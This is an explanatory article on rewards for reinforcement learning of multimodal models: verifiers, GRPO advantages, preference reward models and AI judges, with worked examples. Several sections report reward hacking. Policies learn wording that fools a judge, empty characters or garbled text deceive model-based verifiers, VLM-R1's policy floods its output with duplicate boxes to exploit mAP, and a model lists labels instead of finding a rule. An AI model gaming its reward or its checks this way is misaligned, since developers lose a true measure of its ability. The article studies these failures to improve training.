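# Rule-based rewards, learned reward models and AI judges in the reinforcement learning of multimodal models

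## How a score changes a multimodal model

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces images, video or sound as well as text. A user can show one a photograph of a street and ask how many cars are in it, or type a sentence and ask for a picture. Developers first train such a model to imitate large collections of existing material, and many then add a phase of reinforcement learning. In that phase the model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and a small change to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The model isn't given a better attempt to copy, so the score alone defines what "better" means. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on the source of the score, which can be a fixed rule, a model trained on preferences, or a general AI model acting as judge.

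Most of the research concerns models that take images as input and write text. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts LLaVA, Flamingo and BLIP-2 among the pioneering open-source examples. In LLaVA, a network already trained on images, called a vision encoder, turns the picture into lists of numbers. A single linear layer converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and question as one sequence and writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) kept this design when it brought reinforcement learning from human feedback to multimodal models.

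### One training step

A multimodal model in training might receive a photograph of a street with seven cars and the prompt "How many cars are in this picture?" The model, called the policy, draws each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Four responses might end in the answers 7, 7, 6 and 9. A program compares each answer with the stored one and returns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The update then changes the policy's parameters so that the two correct responses become somewhat more probable for this photograph and prompt, and the two wrong ones somewhat less. The updated policy then responds to the next prompts.

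Real training runs use larger groups of responses. *GroundingPI* (2026) describes a model that locates objects in images. Its developers draw eight responses for each pair of image and query. During reinforcement learning they also freeze the vision encoder and the layer behind it, so the updates change only how the language model uses the visual information. The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026), from ByteDance, reports drawing 16 responses. The Chinese company DeepSeek also drew 16 per question for its text-only model R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 32 questions per step over 10,400 steps, which comes to more than five million scored responses, too many for people to grade by hand.

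The score is also very coarse. A response may run to thousands of tokens, but typically every intermediate token receives zero and the complete response receives one number at the end (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*).

### From rewards to advantages

A reward of 1 means little by itself. If every response to a prompt earns 1, there is nothing to prefer. Older methods dealt with this by training a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the reward to expect. DeepSeek's researchers dropped that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. They sampled 64 responses to each question and took the group's own average as the expectation. Each response then has an advantage, which sets the direction and size of its update:

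A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

In this formula, r_i is the reward of response i, mean is the average reward in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. In the car-counting group, the mean is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The correct responses get (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and the wrong ones get (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

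| Rewards of the four responses | Mean | Std | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.05 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

A correct response is reinforced more strongly when it is the only one in its group, as the group with a single 1 shows. Four equal rewards give no signal, whether all four responses are right or all four are wrong. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. The exact values also depend on how the standard deviation is computed, since dividing by three instead of four turns ±1 into ±0.87. Prompts that produce equal rewards waste computation, so the Pistis team discards multimodal queries on which all 16 trial responses from strong models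 fail, and during training removes those that the policy already gets right more than 90% of the time.

In the bottom row of the table, a gap of 0.1 between two scores produces the same advantages as the gap between right and wrong, because the division rescales any spread to the same size. This is harmless with an exact rule. But if a judge's grades vary by a few hundredths from one reading to the next, that noise can become the training signal. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains a multimodal research agent with such a judge, and for that reason subtracts the mean but skips the division.

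The remaining steps are the same for all rewards. For every token in a response, GRPO divides the token's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that generated it, then multiplies this ratio by the response's advantage. Training raises the average of these products. GRPO keeps the steps small in two ways. Once a ratio has moved beyond a set band around 1 in the direction that raises the product, moving it further brings no gain. GRPO also subtracts a penalty, the KL term, that grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, a frozen earlier copy.

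All tokens in a response share one advantage, so a response that miscounts the cars in an image twice and reaches the correct total by luck is reinforced as much as one that counts them properly. When there are several images, *ASTERISM* (2026) points out that the update cannot distinguish between an answer read off a single image and one that combines them.

A higher benchmark score after reinforcement learning is weak evidence, taken alone, that a multimodal model sees better. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Same Reward, Different Skills* that this kind of training raises scores on vision-language benchmarks even when it includes no visual information. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find a target in scenes, using ordinary GRPO and a reward for correctness and format. Its accuracy at finding the target rose from 0.425 to 0.875 on scenes more crowded than any in training.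 When they trained on blank gray canvases instead, almost none of that gain appeared, even though the test used real images. Adding a caption that contained the answer during training cut the gain by nearly two thirds. The reward was the same in each case, so the gain depended on whether the training task required the model to use the image.

### Three sources for the score

The street photograph can serve for all three sources, with a different prompt for each.

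The question "How many cars are in this picture?" has one correct answer. A short program can score a response by extracting the number and comparing it with the stored correct answer, called the reference answer. This score is a rule-based reward, also called a verifiable reward.

A request to describe a photograph has many good responses, and no simple program can tell whether two paragraphs describe the same scene. Developers can instead use a judge, a general language or vision-language model that scores the response according to written instructions. They may also give the judge the photograph, a reference description or both.

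The task "Write a caption people will like" has no reference answer, because the standard is people's taste. Developers can instead collect pairs of captions, record which caption in each pair people preferred, and train a reward model to score the preferred one higher. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores new captions in place of people.

Yang and colleagues divide the field in the same way, into learned models, rules and judges. The pairing of prompts with reward sources is less strict than the example suggests, since a judge can also check a car count and a reward model can also score a description. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, compare learning from human feedback, from AI feedback and from verifiable rewards, and find that they differ mainly in what the reward means and much less in how the algorithm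 is structured. GRPO needs a number for each response, and it computes the update the same way whether or not that number is correct.

### Why training is harsher than evaluation

A judge that wrongly passes 2% of bad descriptions may be good enough for evaluation, because the responses are fixed before the judge sees them and the error changes the final figure by at most two points. In training, the responses change in reaction to the scores, so it matters most whether the errors follow a pattern.

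Random errors in a reward do limited damage because they favor different wordings at different times, and over many groups their effects largely cancel. A consistent error keeps reinforcing the same wording. Suppose the judge passes any description that ends by assuring the reader that every detail has been checked. For a hard photograph, 15 of 16 responses correctly fail and get 0, while one contains the assurance and gets 1. By the GRPO formula, that response has an advantage of about +3.9, and the others have about −0.26 each. The update makes its wording more probable, including the assurance, so later groups contain the assurance more often and the judge keeps passing it. Once all 16 responses contain it, they all get 1, the advantages are zero, and only the KL penalty pulls the policy back. This is usually called reward hacking, and it can arise from repeated selection alone, without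 any intent on the policy's part.

A further weakness of reward models is that they learn from a finite set of responses. Pan and colleagues explain that as training moves the policy away from that set, the reward model has to extrapolate to text unlike its training data. Its accuracy was measured on the old responses and may not hold for the new ones.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, tested how well such accuracy predicts the performance of a verifier (a program or model that decides whether a response is correct) in training. They used text-only mathematics, where verification is fairly easy. A verifier they trained classified responses more accurately than off-the-shelf models did, but it was easier to exploit as the source of reward, and the reward rose without a matching improvement in the mathematics. Inserting empty characters or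 garbled text was enough to fool most of the model-based verifiers they probed. The size of the effect may differ for images, since these results come from mathematics and small verifiers, but accuracy on a fixed test set is still a poor guide to how a scorer will perform in training.

### From reward models to rules to mixtures

Reinforcement learning of multimodal models began with human preferences. Sun and colleagues describe their 2023 model LLaVA-RLHF as the first large multimodal model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They collected 10,000 human comparisons for $3,000. Crowdworkers chose the response with fewer hallucinations (claims the image does not support) and considered helpfulness only when neither response had any. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used its scores to train LLaVA-RLHF. On LLaVA-Bench, the model reached 94%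 of the level of the text-only GPT-4, compared with 87% for the best earlier methods.

Even this system used more than preferences. The reward model sometimes missed hallucinations, so Sun and colleagues also gave it human-written captions of the image. They deducted reward for length and for wrong answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions. The deduction for wrong answers is effectively a rule-based reward.

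GRPO also started out with a learned reward model. The DeepSeekMath researchers noted that comparing answers within a group suits a reward model trained on comparisons. The shift to rule-based rewards came in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. Its forerunner, R1-Zero, trained on only an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally, and its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek's researchers decided against neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher as saying that almost all reinforcement learning on language models so far that year might have drawn on R1 in some way.

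*Visual-RFT* (2025) brought this approach to vision within two months, replacing the mathematical answer check with checks for visual tasks. Image classification is scored on whether the class is right, and object detection on how much the predicted box overlaps the true one. Its successor, *Visual-RFT++* (2026), extends the approach to models that use tools. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 works, traces the same shift across the field, from human feedback to verifiable rewards and from the older algorithm PPO to GRPO.

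Rule-based rewards never fully replaced reward models, even at DeepSeek. R1's developers returned to reward models to train the final version to write well and avoid harm. They used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

Multimodal developers have since settled on combining several kinds of reward. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes all three sources: rules for format, a prompted multimodal model where a reference answer exists but a rule cannot easily check it, and a reward model where no reference exists. A year later, the Pistis team used a rule or an executable check wherever the task allowed one, because the main danger with a model as judge is that "the policy learns to exploit the judge". It found no such check for questions about long documents, general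 questions about images, or web search, so it used a judge for these despite this danger.

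## Rewards computed by a fixed rule

A rule-based reward needs a target stored with the prompt, a value taken from the response, and a program that compares the two. For a response o and a stored target y, it fits on one line:

reward = match(extract(o), y)

The most common rule-based reward is 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 if it isn't. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the formula in *Beyond Where to Look*. Training never changes the program that computes the reward, which can make the program look more authoritative than it is. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) describes a typical verifier for mathematics as code that extracts a piece of text, normalizes it and compares it with a reference, and points out that each step is a design decision that can go wrong.

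Researchers use the word "verifiable" for three kinds of check. A correctness check compares the answer with the target. A format check looks only at layout, such as whether the tags around the reasoning are present and correctly paired. A keyword check searches for words such as "looking at the image again" as a sign of behavior the developers want. All three are exact and take little compute, but only the correctness check involves the right answer. A response can pass the format check with a wrong number inside the tags, or pass the keyword check without using the image again. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes "reward-form hacking" among the three kinds of hacking it diagnoses.

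The way developers combine the format check with the correctness check affects what a model learns when all its answers are wrong. *MM-EUREKA* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a correct answer and a separate 0.5 for the right format. *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 only if both are right, and −1 otherwise. Suppose all four responses to a hard question are wrong and two of them have the right format. Under the first scheme the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and GRPO turns them into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two responses had been correct. A smaller format reward would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Under the second scheme all four responses get −1, so there is no update.

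### The main matching rules

For a short answer, the simplest rule compares two strings of characters, so "1/2" fails against "0.5". Verifiers for mathematics therefore make further attempts. One that Xin tested tries the exact string, then the numeric value within a tolerance, then a symbolic comparison by a computer-algebra program. The tolerance is relative: a number a counts as equal to the target b if

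|a − b| ≤ 0.0001 × |b|

With a target of 1/3, the response 0.33333 passes because it is off by 0.001%, while 0.333 fails because it is off by 0.1%. The symbolic step is for expressions with no single numeric value. For example, it can establish that x(x + 1) equals x² + x by checking that their difference simplifies to zero.

A relative tolerance permits a larger absolute error as the target number grows. At 10,000 the permitted error reaches 1, so the verifier accepts 10,001. Xin found that the verifier rejected every off-by-one answer when the target was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the target was 10,000 or more. This hardly matters for a population read off a chart, but it rewards a wrong answer when the target is an invoice number.

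A model's predicted box around an object almost never matches the target exactly, so the reward needs to give partial credit. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the target is 10 units wide and 10 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 5 units too far to the right, they share 50 square units and cover 150, which gives an IoU of 0.33. The same rule works for segments of video, with time in place of area. If the target runs from 10 to 20 seconds and the prediction from 12 to 24, they share 8 seconds and cover 14, which gives 0.57. The *Pistis Technical Report* describes using IoU directly as the reward for both tasks.

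For text read from an image, a common score starts from the edit distance, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the response into the target:

reward = 1 − edits / length of the longer string

If a scanned page reads "INVOICE 4817" and the response is "INVOICE 4871", two of the twelve characters need replacing, so a reward based on edit distance is 1 − 2/12 = 0.83. That score is reasonable for a long paragraph but far too generous for an invoice number. Pistis uses exact match for reading text, so the same response would get 0.

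Counts can also earn partial credit, for example by

reward = max(0, 1 − |predicted − true| / true)

In the street photograph with seven cars, the answers 7, 7, 6 and 9 would earn 1, 1, 0.86 and 0.71 under the scaled rule, instead of 1, 1, 0 and 0 under the strict rule. The advantages become +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51, so the 6 loses much less probability than the 9. But the scaled rule can also reinforce wrong answers. If the answers are 6, 6, 9 and 9, the strict rule gives no update, while the scaled rule gives each 6 an advantage of +1, as large as a correct answer might get. Whether this helps depends on whether a policy that miscounts by one is actually getting closer to counting correctly.

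Agents that operate a computer or phone receive a screenshot and an instruction, such as "Open the settings", and respond with an action. A program scores the action by checking its type first and then its details. If the settings button runs from 100 to 180 pixels across and from 40 to 70 down, a click at (150, 60) earns 1 and a click at (150, 75) earns 0. A keyboard shortcut that opens the settings also earns 0, unless the program checks the resulting state of the device instead of the action.

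Whether a difference between a response and the reference answer matters depends on the task. "43" and "43.0" are the same answer to a sum, but if the task is to transcribe a receipt that reads "43.0", the response "43" leaves out two characters. No single matching function is right for both tasks. *VeriEvol* (2026), a method for producing visual mathematics problems, therefore stores each problem with the canonical form of its answer and a specification of its checker. It admits a problem to reinforcement learning only if a deterministic check exists for it.

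### Finding the answer in the response

The program has to find the answer before it can compare anything, and a response may contain dozens of numbers. Developers usually tell the model to put its final answer in a marked place, such as a pair of tags, a LaTeX box, or a line that starts with four hash signs. In an arithmetic task from *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program takes the integer after the last group of four hash signs or, if there is none, the last integer in the response. This fallback correctly returns 43 for "so the total is 43", but wrongly returns 2 for "the total is 43, and I checked it in 2 ways".

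The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this kind of extraction simple but brittle. *RLAR* (2026) reports that three policies trained with learned reward models scored 0.00 on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K. The instructions asked for four hash signs on those problems and a LaTeX box on another set, but the policies had come to use the box everywhere, which *RLAR* calls "format hacking". These zeros mostly reflect the extraction rule and don't measure how well the policies did the arithmetic.

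Smaller distortions are common. *ASTERISM* scored the same outputs from 21 models with its own program and with the official code of eight benchmarks, and accuracy on a benchmark differed by as much as 17.5 points between the two. An older example is VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs whose stored answers are mostly one or two words. According to *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024), GPT-4V scored 77.2 on it, while moondream2, a model with only 1.9 billion parameters that had seen some of VQAv2 in training, scored 79.4. The smaller model had learned what the stored answers look like; it did not understand photographs better. A policy trained with reinforcement learning can learn the same thing from its reward.

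Careful extraction can work very well on short, closed answers. The ASTERISM program takes the last explicit answer in the requested form and rejects responses that name several options. An annotator who did not know its decisions agreed with it on 599 of 600 outputs.

### Why developers prefer rules

The most obvious reason to use a fixed rule is that it needs little computing power. Xin ran 307,420 checks on five machines without graphics processors. Without such a rule, a training run like R1-Zero's, with more than five million responses to score, would need millions of calls to a second neural network.

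A rule also gives identical responses identical rewards, so any gap between two rewards in a group comes from a difference between the responses. This matters a lot under GRPO, which normalizes rewards within each group and can make a gap of a few hundredths count as much as a large one. The rewards are repeatable only if the rule's settings stay the same. Two configurations of the same verification library, Math-Verify, disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs that Xin gave them.

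Finally, a fixed rule leaves no second model to fool. The empty characters and garbled text that deceived model-based verifiers in mathematics have no effect on a comparison of two numbers. The answers that a rule accepts in mathematics are nearly always right. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured a precision above 99% for three widely used rule-based verifiers, meaning that fewer than 1 in 100 accepted answers were wrong, in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the retitled version of their study of mathematical verifiers. Rules can still be hacked, as the detection case at the end of this section shows, so Zhou and colleagues go too far when they write that using verified rewards instead of a neural reward model prevents reward hacking.

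### Correct answers marked wrong

An answer-matching rule usually errs by rejecting a correct answer (a false negative), so the relevant measure is recall, the share of correct answers that the rule accepts. Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and collected two responses to each problem. They labelled the responses with GPT-4o, after checking that its labels agreed closely with human ones. The rules' average recall was 86%, so they rejected about one correct answer in seven. Recall fell to 78% on the hardest of the four datasets, and one rule's recall was only 47% on general science questions. The rejected answers were typically equivalent to the stored answer but written differently, such as "180 minutes" where the stored answer is "3 hours", or 90° where it is 0.5π.

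Recall also fell as the models producing the responses got stronger, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are more complicated and can be written in more ways. A rule that works well enough at the start of training may therefore work less well by the end.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a larger figure in *TinyV*. They had two language models regrade 226,000 responses that a rule-based verifier had rejected. Both models judged 38.5% of them correct, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, not of all responses, though the paper's abstract is unclear on this point. The most common cause of the wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the response or the stored answer, followed by formatting and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

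Some of the causes are trivial. Xin rewrote 4,990 stored answers in ways guaranteed to preserve their meaning, so every rejection is an error.

| Verifier | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Most frequent cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeek's mathematics work | 95.2% | whitespace and punctuation |
| Three-step cascade (string, number, symbols) | 87.3% | crashes and parsing errors |
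| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | whitespace and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | whitespace and punctuation |

With Math-Verify's default setting, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures. An expression that passed could fail once a period was added after it. Real models do not produce these rewrites equally often, so the percentages in the table are not error rates for training. But they do show that much of the problem is easy to fix, and that two laboratories that both report "rule-based rewards" may be using quite different rewards.

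False negatives harm training in two ways. If the rule rejects every correct response in a group, all the rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Early in a run on deliberately hard problems, Xu and colleagues found that the verifier rejected every response for 50% of prompts, although only 35% of prompts had no correct response. If the rule accepts some correct responses and rejects others, the rejected ones get a negative advantage and the policy learns to avoid a valid way of writing the answer. The overall effect seems moderate. When Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck the rule's rejections during training, the policy's average benchmark score rose from 55.0 to 57.3.

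These measurements all come from text-only mathematics and science. They also apply to diagrams and charts with numeric answers, where developers use the same programs. For example, Meng and colleagues score their multimodal problems with Math-Verify. The measurements are less relevant to boxes or clicks, where the format is rigid and errors are more likely to come from a wrong stored target, which no matching rule can correct. The *ASTERISM* audit of 32,688 questions from 19 public multi-image benchmarks found label or scoring errors in 2.1% and ambiguous or unanswerable questions in another 6.0%.

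Developers can also choose data to suit the rule. *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model of the same name, strips units and currency symbols from stored answers, converts numbers to decimals, and removes most questions whose answers would have to be compared by meaning. This raised the average score on recognition questions by 2.1 points but barely changed the scores for charts and science. But the policy then trains only on problems that are easy to grade, and Xu and colleagues found that a policy trained on easily verified answers did poorly on questions whose answers are hard to verify.

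### Lucky guesses

Multiple-choice questions avoid nearly all of this, since the program only has to compare one letter with another. But a blind guess is right 25% of the time with four options and 10% of the time with ten.

Group sampling worsens the problem of rewarding lucky guesses. If a policy guesses at random 16 times on a four-option question, the chance that at least one guess is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or 99%. The lucky response then gets a large positive advantage, which also reinforces whatever reasoning came before the answer. The common practice of discarding questions on which every response fails would remove such a question only about 1% of the time.

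Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, studied the problem in text-only training. They model the chance that a response with flawed reasoning still picks the right option as

(1 − λ) × s + λ / n

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of pure guessing, and s is the pull of the correct option on a policy that hasn't worked out the answer, for instance because the other options are obviously silly. Take λ = 0.5 and s = 0.6. With four options, 42.5% of the flawed responses earn the reward. Going to ten options only brings this down to 35%. Keeping four options but making the wrong ones plausible, so that s falls to 0.2, brings it down to 22.5%.

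Their experiments partly support this. They trained models on questions cut down to two options and tested them on questions with ten. Qwen2-7B scored 39.9% when the wrong option kept for training was the weakest, 46.7% when it was random and 47.0% when it was the strongest. The weakest options therefore lowered the score considerably, while the strongest were hardly better than random ones. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order, at 49.4%, 52.4% and 53.2%.

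Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give a rough way to compare guesses with false negatives. If errors are random, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

One rule-based verifier in the survey rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a standard mathematics test and accepted no wrong ones, so its J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) is 0.90. Blind guessing among four options gives a false positive rate of 25% and a J of 0.75. By this measure, guessing is a worse problem than rejected correct answers, though real errors aren't fully random, and a policy with partial knowledge of the answer does better than a blind guess.

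Most multimodal developers also avoid training on multiple-choice or yes/no questions. Meng and colleagues keep only fill-in-the-blank problems, the Pistis team rewrites multiple-choice questions as open ones, and Sarch and colleagues drop datasets of yes/no questions. Zhou and colleagues instead convert their data to multiple choice to make it easy to check. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) gives a further reason for caution about that format. It reports that harmless changes, such as different labels for the options, substantially shift the accuracy of vision-language models, and that multiple-choice scores correlate only weakly to moderately with open-ended ones.

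### Right answers that did not need the image

All tokens in a response share one advantage, so a correct final answer also reinforces any earlier misreading of the image. Lu and colleagues note that a policy can reach a correct answer through language priors, by giving the usual answer to that kind of question.

How often this can happen depends on the questions. In the *ASTERISM* audit, 21.2% of the questions meant to require several images could be answered from one, and another 3.0% from the wording alone. Among multi-image mathematics problems from one benchmark, 16.1% could be answered from the wording alone. The audit covered test questions, so the share in training data may differ. *ASTERISM* also tested 22 public models derived from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, most of them by reinforcement learning, on questions that do need several images. The best scored only 1.6 points higher than the original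 model. Such a small gain would be expected if the reward had never required the policy to combine images.

The obvious countermeasure is to remove questions that a model can answer with the image hidden, as the Pistis team does. But a reward for the final answer still gives the same score to a derived result and a guess that happened to survive checking, as *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out for difficult science questions. The paper conjectures that training with such rewards teaches models to guess and check, but does not test this.

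### Scores too coarse to rank responses

A reward of 0 or 1 divides responses into two groups but does not rank the responses within each group. A geometry solution with one mistake in its last line gets the same 0 as an incoherent one.

Groups in which every response gets the same reward can destabilize training as well as waste computation. Meng and colleagues trained one version of their model on all groups and another only on groups with mixed results. Without the filter, accuracy rose at first, then dropped to nearly zero, and the responses became much shorter, while training with the filter stayed stable. However, filtering leaves the reward as coarse as before and discards the prompts on which a finer reward would have been most useful.

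Graded rules can also fail to distinguish better answers from worse ones. IoU is 0 for any two boxes that don't overlap, so a predicted box just beside the target scores the same as one in the opposite corner of the picture.

### VLM-R1 and the detection metric

In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran into a more serious problem when they rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for object detection. The model received an image and a list of objects, some of them not in the image, and had to return a labeled box for every listed object that was there.

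The reward was mean average precision (mAP), the field's standard metric. For each category, mAP combines the share of predicted boxes that are correct with the share of real objects that have a box, then averages the results over the categories. It was computed with the official code of the COCO benchmark, which leaves out any category that has no real object in the image. During training the code scored one image at a time, so boxes for absent categories did not lower the reward, and boxes for present ones could raise it. The policy learned to predict every category on the list, and its outputs grew dramatically longer and filled with duplicate boxes.

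The repair multiplies the metric by a penalty for surplus boxes:

reward = mAP × min(1, true boxes / predicted boxes)

Suppose the image contains two dogs and the list reads "dog, bicycle, umbrella". A response with two accurate dog boxes has an mAP of 1 and a penalty factor of 1, so its reward is 1. If it adds four boxes for bicycles and umbrellas, the mAP stays at 1 because the code ignores both categories, but the penalty factor drops to 2/6 and the reward falls to 0.33.

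| Reward in training | mAP on a COCO subset | Score on OVDEval, a harder detection test |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.2 | 25.5 |
| mAP alone | 11.8 | 21.7 |
| mAP with the penalty | 21.1 | 31.0 |

Training on the unmodified metric made the model worse. The decline showed up in the test because it used the whole dataset, in which all 80 categories occur somewhere, so boxes for absent objects counted as errors. With the penalty, the policy began to identify in its reasoning which objects were present before drawing any boxes. But recall improved less than precision across three model sizes. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, which makes the policy more reluctant to predict a box it is unsure of.

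The failure came from a mismatch between the metric and the task, since the reward used no neural model and the code worked as its developers intended. Across their survey, Gupta and Joshi find the same division between rules that match answers, which mostly err by rejecting good responses, and rules that test a stand-in for the task, which err by accepting bad ones. In one of their examples, models had to find a logical rule that explains some labeled cases, but the checker tested only whether the labels came out right. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels instead of finding a rule.

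## Reward models trained on preferences

When a task has no reference answer, such as writing captions that people will like, developers can train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses. They usually start from an existing vision-language model and replace its final layer, which computes a probability for every possible next token, with a small network called a scoring head. The resulting model takes the image, prompt and response as input and outputs a single number as the score, without generating any text.

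### The preference loss

For each pair, the model scores the two responses separately. Training then reduces

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that a person prefers the chosen response. This way of modeling comparisons goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952.

Suppose people preferred "Rush hour, and nobody is rushing" to "A street with cars" as a caption for the street photograph, but the untrained reward model scores them 0.4 and 1.2, respectively. The difference is −0.8, so the model assigns a probability of 31% to the choice people made, and the loss is 1.17. The update raises the first score and lowers the second.

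| r_chosen | r_rejected | Difference | σ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 3.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The gradient on the two scores is proportional to 1 − σ, so a pair in the wrong order has more than ten times the effect of the pair in the bottom row. The label records only which response won, so a mild preference for one wording counts the same as a strong objection to a response that invents a pedestrian. The difference in strength appears in the data only if people choose more consistently in the second case.

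The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both does not change it. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, point out that the added amount can differ between prompts. A caption that scores 3 for one photograph may therefore be worse than a caption that scores 1 for another.

Shifting all of a prompt's scores by the same amount does no harm in GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean cancels the shift. The shift matters when a score must be meaningful by itself, for example alongside a rule's 0 or 1. The sigmoid function σ maps scores of 0.4 and 1.2 to 0.60 and 0.77. Adding 5 to both scores first, which the loss permits, gives 0.996 and 0.998. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) recenters each reward model so that the initial policy's average score is 0. This makes reward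 models comparable on average, but a single constant can't remove shifts that differ between prompts.

### How BaseReward was built

In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the main design choices for a reward model one at a time and used the results to build one. Their model starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Its scoring head has two layers with a SiLU activation between them.

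Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. On VL-RewardBench, a set of image questions with paired responses, a single-layer head averaged 70.3% across categories and the two-layer head 75.6%. Heads with three to five layers scored between 68.6% and 72.7%. Some of these gaps are probably due to chance. Two layers with no activation function between them can compute only what one layer can, yet they scored 71.0%, and five layers beat four by about 4 points.

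The researchers also tried a penalty that keeps scores near zero, which would have reduced arbitrary shifts. Accuracy generally fell as they increased its weight, so they left it out.

For training data, they tried more than ten preference datasets separately and kept seven, three multimodal and four text-only, with 2.8 million pairs in all. Text-only pairs turned out to help a great deal with scoring responses about images:

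| Training pairs | Average on multimodal benchmarks | Mathematics | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMPR (2 million, with images) | 64.0 | 75.1 | 95.5 |
| R1-Reward data (200,000, with images) | 74.0 | 79.0 | 78.4 |
| Ultra-Hard (63,000, text only) | 71.5 | 76.7 | 62.6 |
| Olmo-2 (378,000, text only) | 69.8 | 73.9 | 57.6 |

The text-only pairs contain a lot of mathematics and safety material, and much of what makes an argument sound is the same with or without a picture. Detecting a hallucination, however, requires checking a claim against the image, and the last column shows that the text-trained models did this only modestly better than guessing. Adding multimodal pairs, in turn, did not improve the scoring of text-only responses.

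BaseReward scored 82.2% on VL-RewardBench, against 71.9% for the best earlier reward model, R1-Reward. It also led on the MM-RLHF benchmark with 91.8%. In the paper's table, it came second on Multimodal RewardBench, with 72.8% to R1-Reward's 82.2%, which contradicts the abstract's claim of a new best result there. The developers have since used BaseReward to train a policy.

A score like this doesn't require a reference answer, and it can rank four responses that a fixed rule would all mark 0. Scoring also takes little compute, because eight responses require eight passes through the network and no text generation.

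A program can also generate the preference pairs. Li, Fan and colleagues used one to change a single fact in each caption they took from the web, such as "a red fence" to "a blue fence", and treated the original as preferred. The program made 22,000 pairs in ten seconds. They trained only a scoring head, with a few thousand parameters, and kept the rest of the model fixed. A 32-billion-parameter model with this head scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, above GPT-4o's 65.8% but well below BaseReward.

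### Reward models that write a comparison first

A score alone doesn't show whether the reward model detected a hallucination or merely favored the longer caption. R1-Reward reads two responses together, writes an analysis and ends with "1" or "2" to indicate the better one. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) developed it from the same 7-billion-parameter model as BaseReward.

Its training had two stages. GPT-4o first wrote analyses for 200,000 preference pairs, and the model learned to imitate them. Reinforcement learning followed on the pairs that GPT-4o had not judged correctly at the first attempt. Since each pair has a known winner, a rule could supply most of the reward:

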